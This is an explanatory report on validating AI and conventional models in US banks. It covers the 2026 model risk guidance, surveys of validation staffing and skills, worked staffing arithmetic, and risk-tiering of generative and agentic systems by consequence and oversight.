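# The capability gap in model risk management: validating AI systems that cannot be fully inspected

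## What model validators do and why AI makes it harder

In banking, a model is a calculation that turns data into an estimate used to make decisions, such as the chance that a borrower will default, the value of a bond, or the likelihood that a payment is fraudulent. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a wrong model, or on a good model used for a purpose it does not suit. Model risk management consists of the policies, people and checks a bank uses to find and limit that risk. Its central activity is validation, which is independent work to establish whether a model is sound and fit for its intended use. Validators may be employees or outside experts, but they did not build the model.

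The main official description of this work in the United States is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators issued jointly in April 2026. Its principles are general, so this section illustrates them with a single invented model.

### The life of a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank wants to score applications for personal loans. Its developers begin with a statement of purpose: the model will estimate the probability that an applicant defaults within 24 months, and loan officers will use the estimate to approve or refuse loans of up to $25,000. The developers collect records of loans from 2019 through 2022, whose outcomes the bank now knows, and fit a logistic regression, a long-established method for the job. It multiplies each fact about the applicant (income, existing debt, missed payments and so on) by a weight,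 adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a probability p:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₅x₁₅

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are fifteen facts about the applicant. The b's are the weights, which software sets so that the formula fits the past loans as closely as possible. The developers then test the formula on loans that were not used to fit it. Some come from the same years (an out-of-sample test). Others come from 2023 (an out-of-time test), to check whether the pattern still holds in a later period.

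The validator starts with conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design, data and assumptions suit its purpose. Because the model has only fifteen weights, the validator can do part of this by reading them. More debt should raise the estimated probability of default, so if the weight on debt has the opposite sign, something is wrong. Other faults do not show in the formula. The records cover only people the bank lent to, so the model has learned nothing directly about the kind of applicant the bank used to refuse, yet it will score those applicants too. The validator has to notice that they are missing from the data, judge how much this matters, and document it.

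Outcomes analysis comes next, the comparison of the model's outputs with what actually happened. Say the model gave 10,000 borrowers from 2023 an average default probability of 4%, which implies 400 defaults. If 415 of them defaulted, chance could easily explain the difference, because with independent defaults the standard deviation is about 20. If 620 defaulted, the model understates the risk. (Defaults are not really independent, since a recession hits many borrowers at once. The true margin is therefore wider than 20, and a careful validator would look at the economy of those years before blaming the formula.)

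A manager or committee then decides whether to approve the model, often with conditions. Validation generally comes before first use, but the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept that an urgent business need may require using a model before it is validated. In that case they suggest informing the relevant people of the model's limitations, restricting its use, or monitoring its performance more closely.

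Approval covers one use. If the credit card division uses the score to set spending limits, nobody has checked that the formula works for credit cards, although it has not changed and may be as accurate as ever. The agencies say that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high model risk when people misapply it.

The last of the three parts of validation, ongoing monitoring, continues for as long as the bank uses the model. A year after launch, for example, the bank might start taking applications through a price-comparison website, where applicants are younger and have shorter credit histories. Staff can see that shift in the inputs within weeks, but they will not know for two years whether the scores for these people were right. Monitoring therefore relies on indirect signs at first and on outcomes only later. When performance slips, the bank can adjust the output by hand (an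 "overlay"), re-estimate the weights, or build a new model, which restarts the whole process.

### Who checks whom

Bankers call the usual division of these duties the three lines of defense. The developers and the lending managers who use the score form the first line, and validators form the second. Internal auditors, the third line, examine whether the bank's rules for models are rigorous and whether people follow them, rather than scoring the 10,000 borrowers again. The agencies describe much the same roles in the 2026 guidance without using the phrase, but they now insist less on internal audit. The consultancy Management Solutions compared the old and new texts in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and found that internal audit, once a fixed component, now appears only "in cases where" a bank has included it in its arrangements.

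Regulators want validators to provide "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. When the Federal Reserve introduced the idea to banks in 2011, it said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Any one of these can be missing on its own. A well-intentioned validator who has never worked with a method may miss its flaws, while one whose bonus depends on loan volume may see a flaw and keep quiet. A validator who lacks influence may report a flaw, and the bank may still launch the model on schedule.

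The 2011 guidance put great weight on the independence of validators, including separate reporting lines. In 2026 the agencies wrote instead that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on the bank's organizational structure. This change has some merit, since a separate department that cannot follow the mathematics offers little beyond independence, and a small bank may have only one person who understands a model well enough to criticize it. Rigor is harder for outsiders to check, though, because they can see reporting lines on an organization chart but need the skill to do the review themselves to judge its rigor. Independence remains part of the agencies' definition of effective challenge, but they now put more emphasis on technical skill.

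### The US guidance from 2011 to 2026

For fifteen years, the reference text on model risk management was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, helped develop the guidance and issued it at the same time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes what followed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. In 2021, the agencies added a statement on models for detecting money laundering. On April 17, 2026, all three agencies replaced the 2011 text with new guidance, numbered SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. In its cover letter, *Revised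 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve attributed the revision to its supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modeling.

The new definition of a model is narrower. It covers only a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance and turns data into numerical estimates. The word "complex" is new, and the agencies expressly exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The logistic regression above seems to qualify, but a fixed rule that rejects every applicant under 18 does not. The definition of model risk is also narrower. The 2011 text referred to adverse consequences, while the 2026 text refers to adverse *financial* consequences. Read literally, the new wording covers a wrongly refused borrower only to the extent that the refusal costs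 somebody money.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, but it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or engages in activities unusual for a community bank.

The guidance is also not binding. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. So an examiner cannot criticize the bank merely for departing from the guidance, but can still act if careless use of the loan model endangers the bank. The change may matter most inside banks. A validator who wanted to delay a launch could once cite the regulator's expectations. That argument is now weaker, so the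 validator has to rely more on the bank's own policy and on convincing findings.

Another footnote excludes generative AI (models that produce text, code, images or other content) and agentic AI from the scope, describing both as "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI systems choose and carry out a series of actions through tools such as databases or payment systems. For the excluded systems, the agencies tell banks to rely on their general risk management and governance. Other machine-learning models remain in scope, so a bank that replaces its logistic regression with a more complex machine-learning model can apply the same principles as before.

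Examiners may still ask about excluded systems. Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI governance, vendor risk and "kill switches" (the means of shutting a system off) in every routine examination. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems.

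With the April guidance, the OCC also announced that the agencies would publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI. This formal invitation to comment does not appear to have come out by early December. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's commentary of July 9, still describes it as planned. It is not in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which run to December 2, or the OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026), which run to November 18. Bulletins 1 and 14 are missing from the list, but their numbers place them before late April, well before CRA's commentary. The Federal Reserve or the FDIC could have published a request alone, though the agencies planned a joint one.

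### Four reasons why a system cannot be fully inspected

The logistic regression was unusually easy to validate because it had only fifteen weights, gave the same answer every time for the same input, and produced only one kind of output. The validator could also see every weight. AI systems lack some or all of these properties.

Validators usually lose readability first. Suppose the developers replace the regression with a model that adds up the results of 1,000 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The new model may well predict default better. The validator can read any tree in it, but no one can hold 1,000 trees in mind and say what they do together, so seeing the whole model does not help much. Where it is impractical to evaluate a model's theoretical construction, the agencies suggest in their 2026 guidance using interpretability measures (calculations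 that estimate how much each input contributed to a result) or comparing the model with others.

The bank may instead buy its score from a vendor that keeps the code, weights and training data private. The validator then has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. The hidden formula might be another fifteen-weight regression that any competent analyst could check in an afternoon. The obstacle is the vendor's ownership of the model, so any remedy would have to come through the contract.

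Suppose the bank also uses a language model to read applicants' pay slips and report their monthly income. The model writes its answer piece by piece, typically drawing each piece at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same pay slip may produce $4,200 on one run and $2,400 on another. One correct answer therefore proves little, and the validator has to estimate an error rate from many runs. If 300 independent runs on similar pay slips produce no errors, the validator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without an error.

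Finally, the bank might hand the whole application to an agent that can fetch credit files, write to the applicant, correct records and release the money. With only ten possible actions at each step, twenty steps would allow 10²⁰ possible sequences, before counting what the agent might write in each message. Validators could not test them all, even if the agent behaved identically on every run and its developer published every line of code.

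Regulators have noticed the same difficulties. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the OCC's November framework mentions opacity, non-determinism, reliance on third-party or continuously updated models, and capacity to act ("super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI in general). A vendor's agent built on a large language model presents all four difficulties. A bank that confuses them can easily buy the wrong remedy. For example, software for explaining predictions does little about a vendor's secrecy, and full access to a vendor's language model does not make its answers less variable.

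### The capability gap

Validators have never had complete evidence, even for older regression models, and the agencies concede that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation. The capability gap is therefore the difference between the evidence needed to justify approving a system and the evidence that validators can produce with the staff, tools and access they have.

On this definition, the size of the gap depends on the decision and the bank as well as the AI system. If a bank uses the 1,000-tree model to choose which existing borrowers to telephone with a reminder, a modest test of accuracy may be enough, and a small team can supply one. But if the model refuses loans with no human involved, the same team may produce far less evidence than the decision requires. A bank can therefore narrow the gap by producing more evidence or by restricting the model's use until the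 evidence it has is enough. The restrictions that the agencies suggest for models in use before validation is complete are an example of the second approach.

Hiring and training can supply some of the missing evidence. The table sorts examples from the loan business by what would supply it.

| Evidence the bank wants | Why the bank lacks it | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the 1,000-tree score ranks the 2023 borrowers correctly | No one on the team can build the test | A trained analyst and a few weeks |
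| How often the pay-slip reader misstates income | The team has run each document once | Software for repeated runs, and staff to grade the answers |
| Which borrowers the vendor's score learned from | The vendor withholds the records | The vendor's consent or a better contract |
| How many of this month's borrowers will default within 24 months | The 24 months have not passed | Time |
| A complete account of why the pay-slip reader chose a particular figure | No present method yields one for a large language model | Nothing at present |
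| Proof that the agent will never pay the wrong person, whatever it meets | No one can test every sequence of actions | Nothing at present, though a hard limit on its permissions can make the proof unnecessary |

A rough way to classify a new case is to ask whether a far better-equipped team with the same access could produce the evidence. If it could, the bank lacks staff or tools, and money will fix the problem. If only the vendor's own engineers could, the obstacle is access. If even they could not, hiring more validators will not help, and the bank has to limit the system, accept the remaining risk knowingly, or do without the system.

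In practice, the sorting is less clean. Access to a vendor's files can be of little use to a bank where nobody can interpret them. Even when complete evidence is unobtainable, good staff can often get a useful part of it. They cannot prove that the agent will never misdirect a payment, but they can test several thousand awkward cases, find some of the ways it does, and have the developers block them. Methods also improve, so an entry of "nothing at present" needs rechecking from time to time.

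A bank that blames the nature of AI for gaps in its knowledge, when a competent analyst could have run the test, will approve systems with faults it could have found. If it instead treats a limit of current validation methods as a staffing problem, it will hire specialists, receive a longer validation report, and perhaps mistake the length for assurance that nobody can yet give.

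## How far staff, skills and tools fall short

Since 2022, trade associations, consultancies and publishers have repeatedly surveyed banks on how well equipped they are to manage model risk. Most of the surveys found a shortage, whether of people, skills, tools and records, or access to vendors' models.

### People

Risk.net, a trade publication, surveyed 44 banks for a 2026 study of model risk management. Its *Model Risk* page describes the staffing result as an "expanding AI workload, on flat resources". *From gatekeeper to coach*, its overview of the same data, refers to "resource cuts", so some of the 44 have presumably lost staff or budget. The number of models varies widely between banks. Some teams look after 25 to 74, while one very large US bank has between 2,500 and 4,999.

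Other surveys also show that the workload is growing. Moody's polled 79 model risk leaders in January and February 2026 for *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*. Every bank reported having more models than two years earlier, and the number had grown by more than 50% at 9% of the retail banks and 17% of the investment banks. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* draws on a survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It reports that the number of validations per year has risen by more than 10%, and that about 80% of the banks expect more models to need validation over the next year.

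Risk departments as a whole have not grown to match. In McKinsey's *Global risk productivity survey*, which covers more than 40 banks, the typical risk department's share of all staff fell by 0.1 percentage points and its costs held steady. However, credit modeling and analytics teams, which create work for validators, grew by about 10% a year. *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) found a median of two developers for each validator at 53 firms in late 2022. If the number of developers then grew by 10% a year and the number of validators stayed the same, each validator would have to review the work of almost three developers after four years.

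ProSight (2026), the US financial association that now runs the RMA survey, asked banks about missing staff shortly before the new federal guidance came out in April. Respondents at banks of all sizes said they had fewer people than they would ideally have, and most also wanted more support staff who do not validate. ProSight's account does not give the size of the shortfall or the number of respondents. RMA (2024) surveyed 100 senior risk leaders and found that banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 validators and wanted 18 more, an increase of about 16%. This figure measures the shortfall from an ideal team, and a bank with such a shortfall could still do adequate work.

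ProSight also asked what prevents banks from expanding validation. Cost came first (69%), followed by talent and resources (55% each) and technology (18%). In RMA's 2024 survey, the figures were 69% for cost, 56% for talent and 19% for technology. The answers barely changed over two years in which many banks adopted generative AI. Either AI has not changed what limits validation, or the question is too broad to detect the change.

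### Skills

For *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025), Deloitte surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa between July and September 2025. Three quarters had less than 5% of their validation staff working on AI models. At a bank with 20 validators, that is less than one full-time job. The low share does not prove that banks lack skills, since only 67% reported using AI or machine learning at all. Among those that did, 39% named skills and capabilities as a significant challenge, down from 42% in 2023.

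Deloitte asked separately about models that detect financial crime, such as money laundering, payment fraud and breaches of sanctions. Only 40% of respondents had dedicated staff with the expertise to validate them. *The State of Financial Crime Model Risk Management* calls this a "pronounced expertise gap". Yet when Deloitte asked what made these models hard to validate, only 17% of banks chose limited expertise. Far more chose the difficulty of measuring performance (57%), poor data (48%) or the lack of industry benchmarks (45%).

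Hiring would not remove the difficulty that banks cite most, which is that validators can count a money-laundering model's false alarms but not the launderers it misses. When a fraud model misses a payment from a stolen card, the bank usually finds out because the customer complains, but nobody complains about missed laundering. Validators therefore examine by hand a small sample of cases that came close to triggering an alert, a method known as below-the-line testing. A specialist will probably choose and read that sample better than a novice, but it will not include laundering that the model scored as entirely innocent.

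Another explanation for the 17% is that a team that has never employed a specialist may not know what one would have found, and so may not notice the lack of one.

In PwC's *Model Risk Management in 2024* (2025), institutions that used outside staff for model risk work cited a lack of time more often than a lack of skill. The survey covers 65 financial institutions, mostly banks and insurers, that answered between September and December 2024. Of the 43% that used outside staff (only about 28 institutions), 71% said they had more work than their own people could handle, 43% said they lacked skilled people, and 14% said they lacked infrastructure. Respondents could give several reasons.

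### Tools, records and standards

McKinsey found that fewer than 30% of European banks have brought generative and agentic AI into their model risk management. A quarter of the banks in its survey have a dedicated team to validate these systems. Only 18% have written validation standards for generative AI, and 4% have built dedicated tools, although another 43% are developing them. The sample appears to be small, because all the generative AI percentages are consistent with 28 banks, in which case 18% would be five banks and 4% would be one.

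Deloitte asked banks about machine learning in general, including the kinds of credit and fraud models they have used for years, while McKinsey asked about newer systems. This may be why Deloitte's figures look much better, with 76% of the AI-using banks in its survey including AI and machine-learning models in their model risk framework. Only 29% of those AI-using banks consider their framework fully adequate for AI. The tools are often basic too. Of all 87 banks surveyed, 24% run model risk management in Excel and 10% have no tool for it.

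Records are even scarcer. Reporting on the Risk.net study, WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* describes only one bank, a specialist European lender, that keeps and reviews a complete record of its generative AI models' inputs and outputs. About half of banks keep logs but use them mainly for audits or to investigate an event afterward. Without records, a validator cannot measure how often a system goes wrong in daily use.

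Banks rely instead on employees who review the output. ProSight found that 71% use human review to control AI, while 10% test how often a system makes things up and 6% test for bias. According to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, only one in five banks use tools to monitor whether human review works, for example by tracking how many errors reviewers detect, but four of the six very large banks that answered measure this. More than a third of the US bankers in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) could not say with confidence that they had mechanisms to shut AI down.

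Some AI systems are never sent to a validator, so hiring more validators would not help with them. In ProSight's survey, 59% of institutions kept AI systems in an inventory separate from their other models, up from 14% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 42% said they never validate the systems in such an inventory, and another 38% do so only sometimes. The practice may spread now that the federal agencies have left generative and agentic AI out of their model risk guidance.

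### Access

Only 2% of ProSight's respondents said vendors explain the hidden parts of their models very well or extremely well, compared with 1% and 3% in the two previous years. Almost half (48%) said that no more than a tenth of their vendors provide evidence of independent validation.

Banks have little leverage over vendors' refusals. About 88% outsource at least part of the work of building and running models, and 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over model risk failings in three years. ProSight says this is because building a replacement can cost too much. A larger validation team would face the same refusals, though it could do more testing from the outside.

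The surveys overlap, but for each kind of shortage one or two of them provide the most direct evidence.

| Shortage | Most direct evidence | What the publisher asked | Why the answer is hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | ProSight, RMA | How current staff compare with an ideal team | An ideal team may be larger than a bank needs |
| Skills | Deloitte, PwC | Whether the bank has financial-crime specialists; why it uses outside staff | A generalist may cope, and a weak team may not see its own gaps |
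| Tools and records | McKinsey, WatersTechnology | Which standards, tools and logs the bank has | Owning a tool is not the same as using it well |
| Access | ProSight | How well vendors explain their models | Banks may also fail to ask, or to understand the reply |

### How many validators a bank needs

None of these publishers works out how many people a given set of models requires. The arithmetic is simple. For each group of models, multiply the number of models n by the hours h that one validation takes and by the number of validations per year f. Then add up the groups and divide by the hours H that one validator can spend on validation in a year:

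validators = (n₁h₁f₁ + n₂h₂f₂ + …) / H

A hypothetical bank has 400 models, close to the average of 365 that Deloitte found at large banks. It sorts them into three risk tiers by how much harm each model could do, and validates the high tier every year, the middle tier every two years and the low tier every three. It also has 50 uses of generative AI, each needing a yearly validation and two shorter reviews a year because the vendor updates the underlying model or the bank rewrites the model's instructions. A validator has 1,400 hours a year left after holidays, training and meetings. The hours below are assumptions, chosen to be plausible.

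| Work | Number | Hours each time | Times a year | Hours a year | Validators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tier models | 60 | 400 | 1 | 24,000 | 17.1 |
| Middle-tier models | 140 | 160 | 1/2 | 11,200 | 8.0 |
| Low-tier models | 200 | 40 | 1/3 | 2,667 | 1.9 |
| **Conventional models** | **400** | | | **37,867** | **27.0** |
| Generative AI, yearly validation | 50 | 200 | 1 | 10,000 | 7.1 |
| Generative AI, change reviews | 50 | 60 | 2 | 6,000 | 4.3 |
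| **Everything** | **450** | | | **53,867** | **38.5** |

The bank needs 27 validators for its conventional models and about 11 more for generative AI. If it has 27 and hires nobody, it is in roughly the position Risk.net describes, with a growing AI workload and no additional resources.

The total number of validators needed depends heavily on how often generative AI systems change. If each system changes every month rather than twice a year, and the bank reviews every change, the change reviews take 36,000 hours instead of 6,000 and the bank needs 60 validators in all. Doubling the time spent on every low-tier model would add only two validators. A bank in this position would do well to decide which changes need a 60-hour review before it asks for 21 more staff.

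The schedule for the high tier matters nearly as much, and the one assumed here is demanding. RMA found in 2024 that only a quarter of banks validated their highest-risk models every year, while half validated them every two years. Just over half validated moderate-risk models every three years and low-risk models every five. On that slower schedule, the 400 conventional models would need 15 validators rather than 27. Two banks with identical models could therefore report very different shortages because they validate on different schedules.

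Automation could also reduce the number of validators needed. McKinsey says automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50%. Even a 30% cut would lower the bank's requirement from 38.5 validators to 27, enough to offset the whole addition for generative AI. The banks in Deloitte's survey have had more modest results so far, with 26% saying automation had significantly improved the efficiency of their validation and 36% saying it had made no difference.

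### Time spent on low-risk models

Some banks that report a staff shortage also say they waste some of their validators' time. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, Risk.net reports complaints that validators spend scarce time on "models of limited importance". ProSight's figures are consistent with these complaints, since more than half of its respondents reviewed all their lower tiers every 12 months.

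If the invented bank validated all its middle- and low-tier models in full every year, it would need an extra 16,533 hours, the work of about 12 validators. Its generative AI requires 11, so a bank that already validated this way could reassign existing staff to AI instead of hiring more.

But twelve is an upper limit. Banks generally distinguish a yearly review from a full validation, which is much more thorough. Suppose a review takes a quarter as long as a validation, and the bank does one only in years when no validation is due. Yearly reviews of the two lower tiers would then take about 4,100 hours, or a year's work for three validators. Dropping these reviews would free some capacity, but much less than validating generative AI requires.

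Reassigning staff is harder than reallocating hours, because a validator who has spent ten years on interest-rate models cannot immediately start testing a language model. Light reviews of low-tier models are also useful, because a model may have become important since the bank last classified it. For example, a tool that once sorted mail may now determine which complaints a lawyer sees.

The 2026 guidance gives US banks more freedom to cut this work. A bank may decide that a model is immaterial, keep it on a list, and watch for changes that would make it material. About 30% of ProSight's respondents already left their lowest-risk models unvalidated before the guidance came out. ProSight still doubts that staffing needs will ease, because the number and complexity of models keep rising. Misallocated effort probably accounts for some of the reported staff shortage, but it cannot explain missing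 logs or vendors' secrecy.

### How far to trust the figures

Banks graded themselves in all of these surveys, and the results depend on how the questions were worded. More than half of the respondents to Moody's survey described their governance as mature, but only 12% of PwC's respondents gave their model risk function the top mark of five. When Deloitte asked AI-using banks whether their framework was adequate for AI, 29% said yes and 67% said "to some extent". A publisher could truthfully report that nine in ten of these banks have an at least partly adequate framework, or that seven in ten lack a fully adequate one.

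Both the people who answer these surveys and the firms that publish them have an interest in the results. A head of validation who hopes for a bigger budget has a reason to report a shortage, and one who designed the bank's framework has a reason to praise it. Deloitte, McKinsey, PwC and Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, sell advice on these problems, and Moody's sells software for managing models. This may influence which questions the firms ask and which answers they put in the headline, but it does not make their figures false.

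Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026) offers the weakest evidence. In it, 18% of banking executives were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls, and 20% were not confident. The firm surveyed 950 business leaders between February 23 and March 18, 2026, but only 50 of them worked in banking, so the 18% is nine people. Even if the 50 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. Across all industries, 78% lacked full confidence that they could pass such an audit within 90 days and 22% had it (Grant Thornton, 2026), so the banking sample is too small to show that banks are any different. The respondents were finance, technology and operations chiefs and senior managers who report to top executives, and few of them probably validate models themselves. Their doubts could come from missing staff, missing documents or unfamiliarity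 with the controls.

Comparisons between surveys, or between years of the same survey, also need care because the samples differ. ProSight and RMA draw mainly on North American banks and Deloitte mainly on European ones, while the largest regional group in PwC's sample is South American. The share of Deloitte's banks with no model risk tool fell from 28% in 2023 to 10% in 2025, but Deloitte attributes much of the 2023 figure to a sample with more small and Middle Eastern banks.

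Even a perfect count of validators would not show whether they find the faults in models. RMA came closest to asking about this in its survey. Almost 90% of respondents had discovered problems through their regular reviews, though most said this happened less than half of the time. Nobody can turn those answers into a success rate without knowing how many faults the models contained. A team that reports 30 faults in a year may have found 30 out of 32 or 30 out of 300, and its staffing figures would be the same either way.

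## Deciding which AI systems to validate and how deeply

The staffing estimate in the previous section assumed that a bank knew it had 450 models and AI systems and had sorted them by risk. To get there, the bank finds its systems, records the main facts about each, assigns each a risk tier based on the harm it could do, and uses the tier to decide how thoroughly, how often and how independently to check it. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to fix later, because nobody validates a system that is missing from the list.

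### Finding the systems

A conventional credit model usually reaches the validators because its developers need approval to launch it, but AI can enter a bank without anyone asking for approval. A vendor may update software the bank has used for years with a feature that summarizes customer files, or an employee may paste a spreadsheet into a chatbot through a personal account. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, argues that inventories should include even browser extensions and consumer tools that run outside the bank's network. It adds that a bank needs both a policy against unapproved tools and auditable evidence that people follow it.

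A bank can ask each department what AI it uses, but people forget, and some have reason not to tell. It can go through contracts and invoices, though these may not mention a feature that arrived in a free update. Network logs show traffic to the well-known AI providers but not a feature that runs on a software vendor's own servers. To find those features, the bank has to ask each vendor which products contain AI and whether the vendor can switch on new features without notice.

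Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose a survey of departments finds 120 systems, and a search of contracts and logs finds 90, of which 60 were also in the survey. The bank now knows of 150. The survey caught 60 of the 90 systems that the other search turned up, or two thirds. If it also caught two thirds of everything, the total is:

N ≈ (120 × 90) / 60 = 180

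About 30 systems are therefore still missing. This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two searches are independent. That is doubtful here, because a tool that an employee hides from a survey probably doesn't appear in a contract either, so the true number is probably higher than 30.

AI inside purchased software belongs on the list even if the bank never asked for it. In September 2026 the federal banking agencies proposed new guidance on vendors and other third parties. Under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what their service providers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

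### What to record

An inventory entry should show a validator what the system is for, who is responsible for it, what data it uses, what it can do, and exactly which version is running. For the pay-slip reader in the loan example, the purpose might be "reports monthly income for personal loans of up to $25,000", with a note that nobody has approved it for mortgages or self-employed applicants. The owner is a named lending manager. The data are pay slips, which contain names, employers and salaries. The system has permission to open a document and fill in one field, but it cannot approve a loan. The version includes the vendor's model release and the wording of the bank's instructions, because changing either can alter the answers.

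Banks often leave the model version out of their inventory entries, and without it test results soon lose their meaning. If the vendor replaced the model on June 1, an error rate from May doesn't apply to the current system. Recording the version also shows which systems depend on the same model. When fourteen entries name the same vendor's model, one bad update could affect all fourteen at once. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies call this aggregate risk and recommend assessing it alongside the risk of each model.

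The OCC's November framework addresses similar points for generative AI and agents. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may also record what a system is not designed to do, who or what may call on it, and when a person must review its work or suspend it.

### Materiality in the 2026 guidance

For models still covered by the federal guidance, the agencies want banks to match the depth of checking to a model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a model's output affects the bank's decisions, and a bank can often measure it in money, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Assessing purpose takes judgment, and the agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. A high rating on either exposure or purpose justifies closer oversight.

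In the first section's bad case for the loan score, 620 of 10,000 borrowers defaulted, when the model had implied 400. If the average defaulter owed $12,000 and the bank lost 60% of that, the 220 unexpected defaults cost it about $1.6 million. A bank with $100 billion in assets would hardly notice, but the same loss could wipe out a small lender's profit for the year. This difference in exposure is why the agencies say that similar models can present different risks at different banks.

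The agencies treat a model's own weaknesses as inherent risk, which is separate from materiality and rises with complexity, poor data and the number of critical assumptions. A bank then judges inherent risk in light of materiality. The 1,000-tree score has more inherent risk than the fifteen-weight regression it replaces, but both have the same materiality because they decide the same loans. An equally complex model that forecasts staff canteen demand could be immaterial. The agencies offer no formula for combining these judgments, so each bank has to write its own.

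The 2026 definition of model risk covers only financial consequences. If a bank wants other harm to customers to raise the risk tier, it has to add that harm to its own criteria.

### The OCC's framework for generative AI and agents

Since November 4, examiners at national banks have had the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, which covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. Its term for AI, "super intelligence", follows an October executive order. It groups sixteen topics under six "pillars": purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

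An agent that pays suppliers' invoices illustrates all six. Purpose covers which payments it may make, and risk covers what happens if it makes the wrong ones. Control covers whatever blocks a forbidden payment, such as a spending cap. Oversight covers who watches the agent and who is accountable for it. Resilience is the bank's ability to stop the agent, recover the money and keep paying suppliers in the meantime. Assurance covers the tests, records and independent reviews that show the other arrangements still work.

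Morrison Foerster reports that a bank could sort systems by risk by considering the consequence of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, the effect on customers and finances, and how far the system acts on its own. Sensitive data, poor explainability and wide permissions may also count. Human oversight can lower the risk, and the OCC distinguishes two kinds. A human "in the loop" approves each output or action before it takes effect. If the human is instead "on the loop", the system acts without waiting for approval, but the person watches it and has the practical means to intervene.

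The framework creates no duties for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a bad loan caused by AI is still credit risk. Morrison Foerster nevertheless sees the document as a guide to what examiners may consider. State-chartered banks may face a different scheme. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

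### Why consequence ranks above sophistication

The OCC bases risk classification on what a system could do rather than on how advanced it is. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

For example, suppose a language model drafts 20,000 internal memos a year and makes a serious error in 5% of them. Staff catch 90% of these errors, and correcting the remaining 100 costs $200 each, or $20,000 in total. The payment agent handles 500,000 invoices averaging $8,000 and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If nobody recovers the money, its 50 errors cost $400,000. The agent's error rate is one five-hundredth of the language model's, but its errors cost the bank 20 times as much.

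Averages also understate the danger of simple rules, which repeat the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. If a supplier database changes its format and the agent starts reading the wrong account number, all 2,000 of that day's payments, worth $16 million in total, could go to the wrong accounts.

Suppose the bank has to assign tiers to three systems. The payment agent pays any invoice under $50,000 that matches a purchase order, and staff see only a daily total. The bank uses the 1,000-tree credit score to refuse the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants automatically, and loan officers decide the rest. The memo writer cannot send anything, and an employee edits every draft. The bank scores each system from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on four factors.

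| | Payment agent | Credit score | Memo writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversing it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weakness of human oversight | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **9** | **4** |
| **Rank by consequence and control** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| **Rank by technical complexity** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

The two schemes produce opposite rankings. With the hours assumed in the previous section, a bank that ranked its systems by complexity might spend 400 hours on the memo writer and 40 on the agent that can misdirect $16 million in a day.

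Adding up points lets a low score on one factor offset a high score on another. If the high tier starts at 10, the credit-scoring system lands in the middle tier, which seems too low for a system that refuses thousands of people a loan. The bank could correct this with an override that puts any system scoring 3 for consequence in the high tier unless a person approves each action.

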